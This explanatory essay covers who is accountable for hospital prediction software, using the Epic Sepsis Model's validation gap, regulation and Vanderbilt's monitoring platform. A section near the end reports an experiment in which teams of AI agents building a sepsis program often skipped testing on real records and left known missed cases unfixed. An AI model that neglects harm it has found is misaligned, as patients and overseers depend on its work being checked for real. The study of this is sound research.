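Hospitals often can't name the person responsible for software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill, whereas a large US bank can usually name the person responsible for a credit model. The best-documented example of such hospital software is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

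Three years later, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical centre. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

A single alert gave staff little reason to doubt the model. Few patients have sepsis, so many alerts would be false even from a good model. An alert about a patient already on antibiotics looks like a success, although it comes too late to help. The totals looked much worse. About 2,540 of the hospitalizations involved sepsis. By the published error rates, the model flagged about 840 of them, missed 1,700 and raised false alarms in about 6,100 other hospitalizations. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

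### What Epic knew and what hospitals knew

Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, Healthcare Innovation reported. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could get credit for detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

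The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that Epic had answered a different question. Like the cost score, the model predicted an outcome that was easy to find in the records, but hospitals needed it to predict something else.

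Epic knew how it had defined sepsis and gave its documentation only to customers, who also had their own patients' results within days or weeks. A hundred sepsis cases would have been enough to distinguish an AUC of 0.63 from one of 0.76, because the standard error would be about 0.026, a fifth of the gap. Michigan's medical centre sees that many cases in less than two weeks. The difficult part was choosing a definition of sepsis and working out when each doctor had first suspected it.

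Any large hospital could have made this comparison soon after installing the model. Each may have assumed that Epic, or one of its many other users, had done enough testing. But another hospital's result would have been a poor guide, because the model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals and was lowest at the two where sepsis was most common. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

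### The 2026 review and the second version

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
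| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The studies largely supported Epic's figure for the deterioration model. The gap for the end-of-life model may be partly due to the choice of patients, since two of its three studies included only people with cancer. The third covered older adults in general and found 0.82, still below Epic's figure. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that the company already advises customers to validate models locally.

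In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

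Hospitals still need to check the improved version locally. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital system had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. The new version also can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition of sepsis before the model could assess them, and the researchers left these patients out of the accuracy figures.

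Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. This study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may be counted as having sepsis because of the alert, and the alert is then counted as correct. The simulated hospital models had the opposite distortion, because successful treatment made correct warnings look false. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

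Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, avoided the problem by testing the new version before deciding whether to use it. For more than five months in 2024, the software scored patients without showing clinicians the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 on the same 198,494 encounters, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. With the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, were counted. A vendor and a hospital could therefore honestly report different figures and disagree about whether the model works.

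By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations still used the first. Some of those still using the first version may have tested it and found that it worked well enough for their patients. Wong and colleagues did not study whether either version saves lives.

### Several people accountable

Most US hospitals now say they monitor such software. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analysed a 2024 survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI within their patient record systems. Among those users, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. Four in five used models from the company that supplied their patient record system.

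Another 18% said they didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models, and only about 3% said it did not. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, the hospital probably has no effective system for doing so. The positive answers may also overstate how much monitoring takes place, because hospitals were describing their own practice and about half of those invited didn't respond. A yearly look at one model and a weekly check of every model could both count as monitoring.

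Three quarters of the users named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The most common were a special AI committee (66%) and department heads (60%), and 55% named a senior executive. ONC compares this arrangement to banking, where the business that uses a model, the risk managers and the internal auditors each check it.

Several bodies checking a model can be safer than one, but only if they keep checking. Suppose a single owner has a 50% chance of examining the model's results in a given year. If four bodies each independently have the same chance, the chance that nobody looks falls to about 6%. But each may do less because it expects the others to act. If each body's chance falls below about 16%, the four together are less likely to look than the single owner was. They also need to look at different evidence, because four reviews of the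 same vendor summary amount to one check.

The survey didn't ask whether hospitals give each body a distinct job, as banks do, or which body could switch a model off. Shared accountability is a safeguard when each body knows what it must examine and one of them must make the final decision. Otherwise, it creates the problem of many hands within a single hospital.

### Sight, authority and duty

An owner has sight of a system's results, authority to change or stop it, and a duty to look. With a purchased sepsis model, these usually belong to different parties:

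| | Sight | Authority | Duty to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its own test data, and results that hospitals share | Can change or withdraw the model | Depends on contracts and device law |
| Hospital | Scores and outcomes for all its patients | Can set the alert limit or switch the model off, but can't redesign it | Mostly its own policy |
| Clinician | One patient at a time | Can ignore an alert | To the patient, not to count errors |
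| Regulator | Approval documents and incident reports | Can restrict or recall a device | Covers only software that counts as a device |

The hospital is best placed to detect harm from the alerts and act on it, because it can see both predictions and outcomes and can stop the alerts without asking Epic. It most often lacks a person with the duty and the time to compare the two. Individual clinicians are the worst placed because they each see only a few alerts, even though their names appear on the treatment decisions.

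Making a hospital executive responsible for a model leaves open what the vendor is responsible for. If a model performs badly because of how Epic defined sepsis, the hospital can discover the fault and turn off the alerts, but only Epic can correct the definition for every hospital that uses the model. The hospital therefore needs someone at the vendor who must respond to its findings, and the vendor needs results from many hospitals to tell a general fault from a local one.

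### What US and EU law require

In the United States, the FDA regulates some hospital software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the reasons for its recommendations, so a hospital can't assume that the FDA has examined every model it uses. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Few of the 1,700 missed cases at Michigan would have prompted such a report, because doctors also miss sepsis without software and a death can be attributed to the infection.

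In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Its questions covered drift, the warning signs that should trigger a response, and the data that monitoring would need. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request did not set policy or give manufacturers or hospitals a new duty to count errors.

Since 2021, European device law has required manufacturers to collect data on a device throughout its life. They must report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents or expected side effects if it could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. This rule could catch slow aggregate harm that no single incident reveals, but manufacturers depend on hospitals for most of the data.

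The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. A provider, the Act's term for a vendor, must have a plan for monitoring the system after sale and actively collect and analyse performance data. A deployer, such as a hospital, must follow the provider's instructions for monitoring, report risks to the provider and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement covers authority better than access to aggregate data, since a nurse who can override every alert still can't see the totals. Six months of logs would be plenty to detect a fault in a sepsis model at a large hospital, but far too little for a fault like the housing office's, which took 28 months to detect.

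These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. For now, a European hospital that wants a model's errors counted mostly has to arrange this itself or rely on the manufacturer.

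### Vanderbilt's monitoring system

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has tried to bring the three parts of ownership together. Susannah Rose, who works on AI governance there, said in *Beyond Deployment*, a Digital Medicine Society interview, that responsibility for AI in hospitals is usually scattered across departments and that "nobody actually owns it". Vanderbilt puts every AI tool, including those for research and office work, through one review process.

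Embi (2024) described the centre's monitoring platform, VAMOS, to a federal advisory committee as a combination of organizational processes and a dashboard. Part of the platform's original name came from Embi's term "algorithmovigilance". For *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) held nine design sessions with clinicians, managers and technical staff, then interviewed eight people about a working version. Users wanted an overview of all models and a detailed page for each one. The researchers also found it hard to design for teams spread across a health system, whose members have to track the same fault and agree on a response.

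The platform compares each model's results with limits that staff set in advance. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* (2026) lists accuracy, drift, fairness and how staff respond to the model's alerts among the measures. If a result crosses a limit, staff can investigate, notify the teams involved, update the model or pause it. One model on the dashboard predicts which patients will return to hospital.

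Rose warned that a dashboard can work perfectly while nobody acts on it. Vanderbilt's answer is to attach workflows to the measurements, so that someone has to find the cause of a problem. The cause may be misuse rather than a fault in the model. Rose gave the hypothetical example of a kidney model designed for very sick patients in intensive care. If staff used it for outpatients, it could make those patients look healthier than they were and delay their care, and a chart of the model's accuracy in intensive care would not show the problem.

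Vanderbilt has released the platform as open-source software and started a network of health systems to develop it. Its listed members include Oregon Health & Science University, Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco. Embi hopes that hospitals will be able to warn each other about faults. For instance, a hospital with many Hispanic patients might notice a fault that affects them before a hospital with few could detect it. The network could also show how the same model performs in several places, which no single Epic customer could see in 2018.

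There is no evidence yet that VAMOS makes patients safer. Salwei and colleagues studied what users needed from the platform, and Embi called the current release a "1.0 version" without giving results for patients. Vanderbilt is running randomized trials of AI tools, including one meant to prevent blood clots in hospital patients. Those trials can show whether the tools help, but not whether monitoring the tools helps.

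A hospital could test its monitoring with a drill. Staff would run a copy of a model with a known fault, away from patient care, send its results to the dashboard, and measure how long it took someone to notice and order a pause. If the alarm came in a week but the order took three months, better statistics would do little to shorten the delay.

### A safety lead in teams of AI agents

Researchers can't easily assign hospitals at random to give an algorithm one owner or several. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. Either a single agent or a team of nine had to build a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers.

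The agents received 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested each program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. They couldn't do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without promoting misinformation, and those goals also conflicted. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

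On the sepsis task, teams of the most capable model caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the same model working alone. For two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. The next table shows how much each change improved on the basic team, with all five models combined. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

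| Change to the basic team | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 points (not significant) | +4.3 points |
| Written safety document | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points (not significant) |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |

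The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file, including other agents' work. Having a safety lead raised the average score on the sepsis task above that of a single agent. On the news task, it had almost no effect unless the project manager also wrote a safety requirements document. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real records, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it was missing patients. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. The researchers observed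 the behaviours rather than assigning them, so the percentages don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

In another arrangement, which bears directly on the hospital survey, the researchers told all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, this did not close the gap for the three models where it was largest. Requiring programmers to report any concern to the project manager, who would decide what to do, did not close it either. The manager could assign work but had no tools for editing files, and it depended on the programmers to notice a problem.

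The experiment is weaker evidence about people. Agents have no careers to protect, no other patients waiting and no history of being ignored, and they tend to follow an assigned role closely. Each team worked on one short task, whereas a hospital committee may stop paying attention after two years. All the agents came from one company, Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

The safety score also rewards caution more than skill. A program can catch every case by treating every patient, and in this experiment a higher safety score generally came with higher costs. A human safety lead with the same instructions might set a sepsis model's alert threshold so low that nurses stop reading the alerts. An owner in a hospital has to be accountable for false alarms as well as missed cases.

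Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that making everyone responsible works as well as making one person responsible. It also suggests that naming someone responsible is not enough. In the basic teams, an agent noticed the harm in about 27% of sepsis runs and only 7% of news runs, which may be why a lead without a safety document achieved so little on the news task.

### Owner or scapegoat

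Naming an owner can make matters worse if the hospital blames that person for harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A chief medical information officer might answer for 60 models, have no analyst and need a committee's permission to pause any model. After a death, the hospital could blame the officer, and the managers who denied the officer an analyst would escape attention. Other staff might also stop looking for harm because they see the models as the officer's job.

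This is a good reason not to appoint an owner in name only, but leaving the post empty doesn't protect anyone either. When a hospital names nobody, people tend to blame the clinician who ignored an alert, who has even less control over the model. The safety lead in the experiment could change any file, so its success isn't evidence for appointing an owner who can't. Calling Colleen Taylor the owner of Robodebt would not have helped, because she could report wrong debts but not stop them.

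Fear of blame can also lead a well-equipped owner to the wrong decision. If an owner pauses a poor sepsis model and a patient dies of sepsis the next week, people can easily link that death to the pause. The harm from leaving the model on comes from thousands of false alarms spread over many shifts, and nobody connects it with the owner, so leaving it on is the safest choice for the owner's career.

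A rule agreed before launch removes some of that pressure. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* (2026) recommends that a monitoring plan name the responsible people, the alarm limits, how to escalate a problem and the conditions for withdrawing a system. If a sepsis model flags 300 patients a month and 20% of them are expected to have sepsis, the plan might require a pause when fewer than 30 do. The expected number is 60, with a standard deviation of about seven, so chance alone would almost never trigger the rule. An owner who pauses the model under this rule is carrying out the hospital's decision. If an executive overrules the pause, a written record shows who took responsibility for keeping the model on.

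Small hospitals will find this hardest. ONC found that larger, urban hospitals and those in multi-hospital groups were more likely to test models on their own patients. A rural hospital with 25 beds may have one person running all its computer systems, and it might take years to see a hundred cases of sepsis. It could share one person responsible for the model with neighbouring hospitals that use it too, if each hospital agrees in advance to let that person see its results and switch off its alerts.
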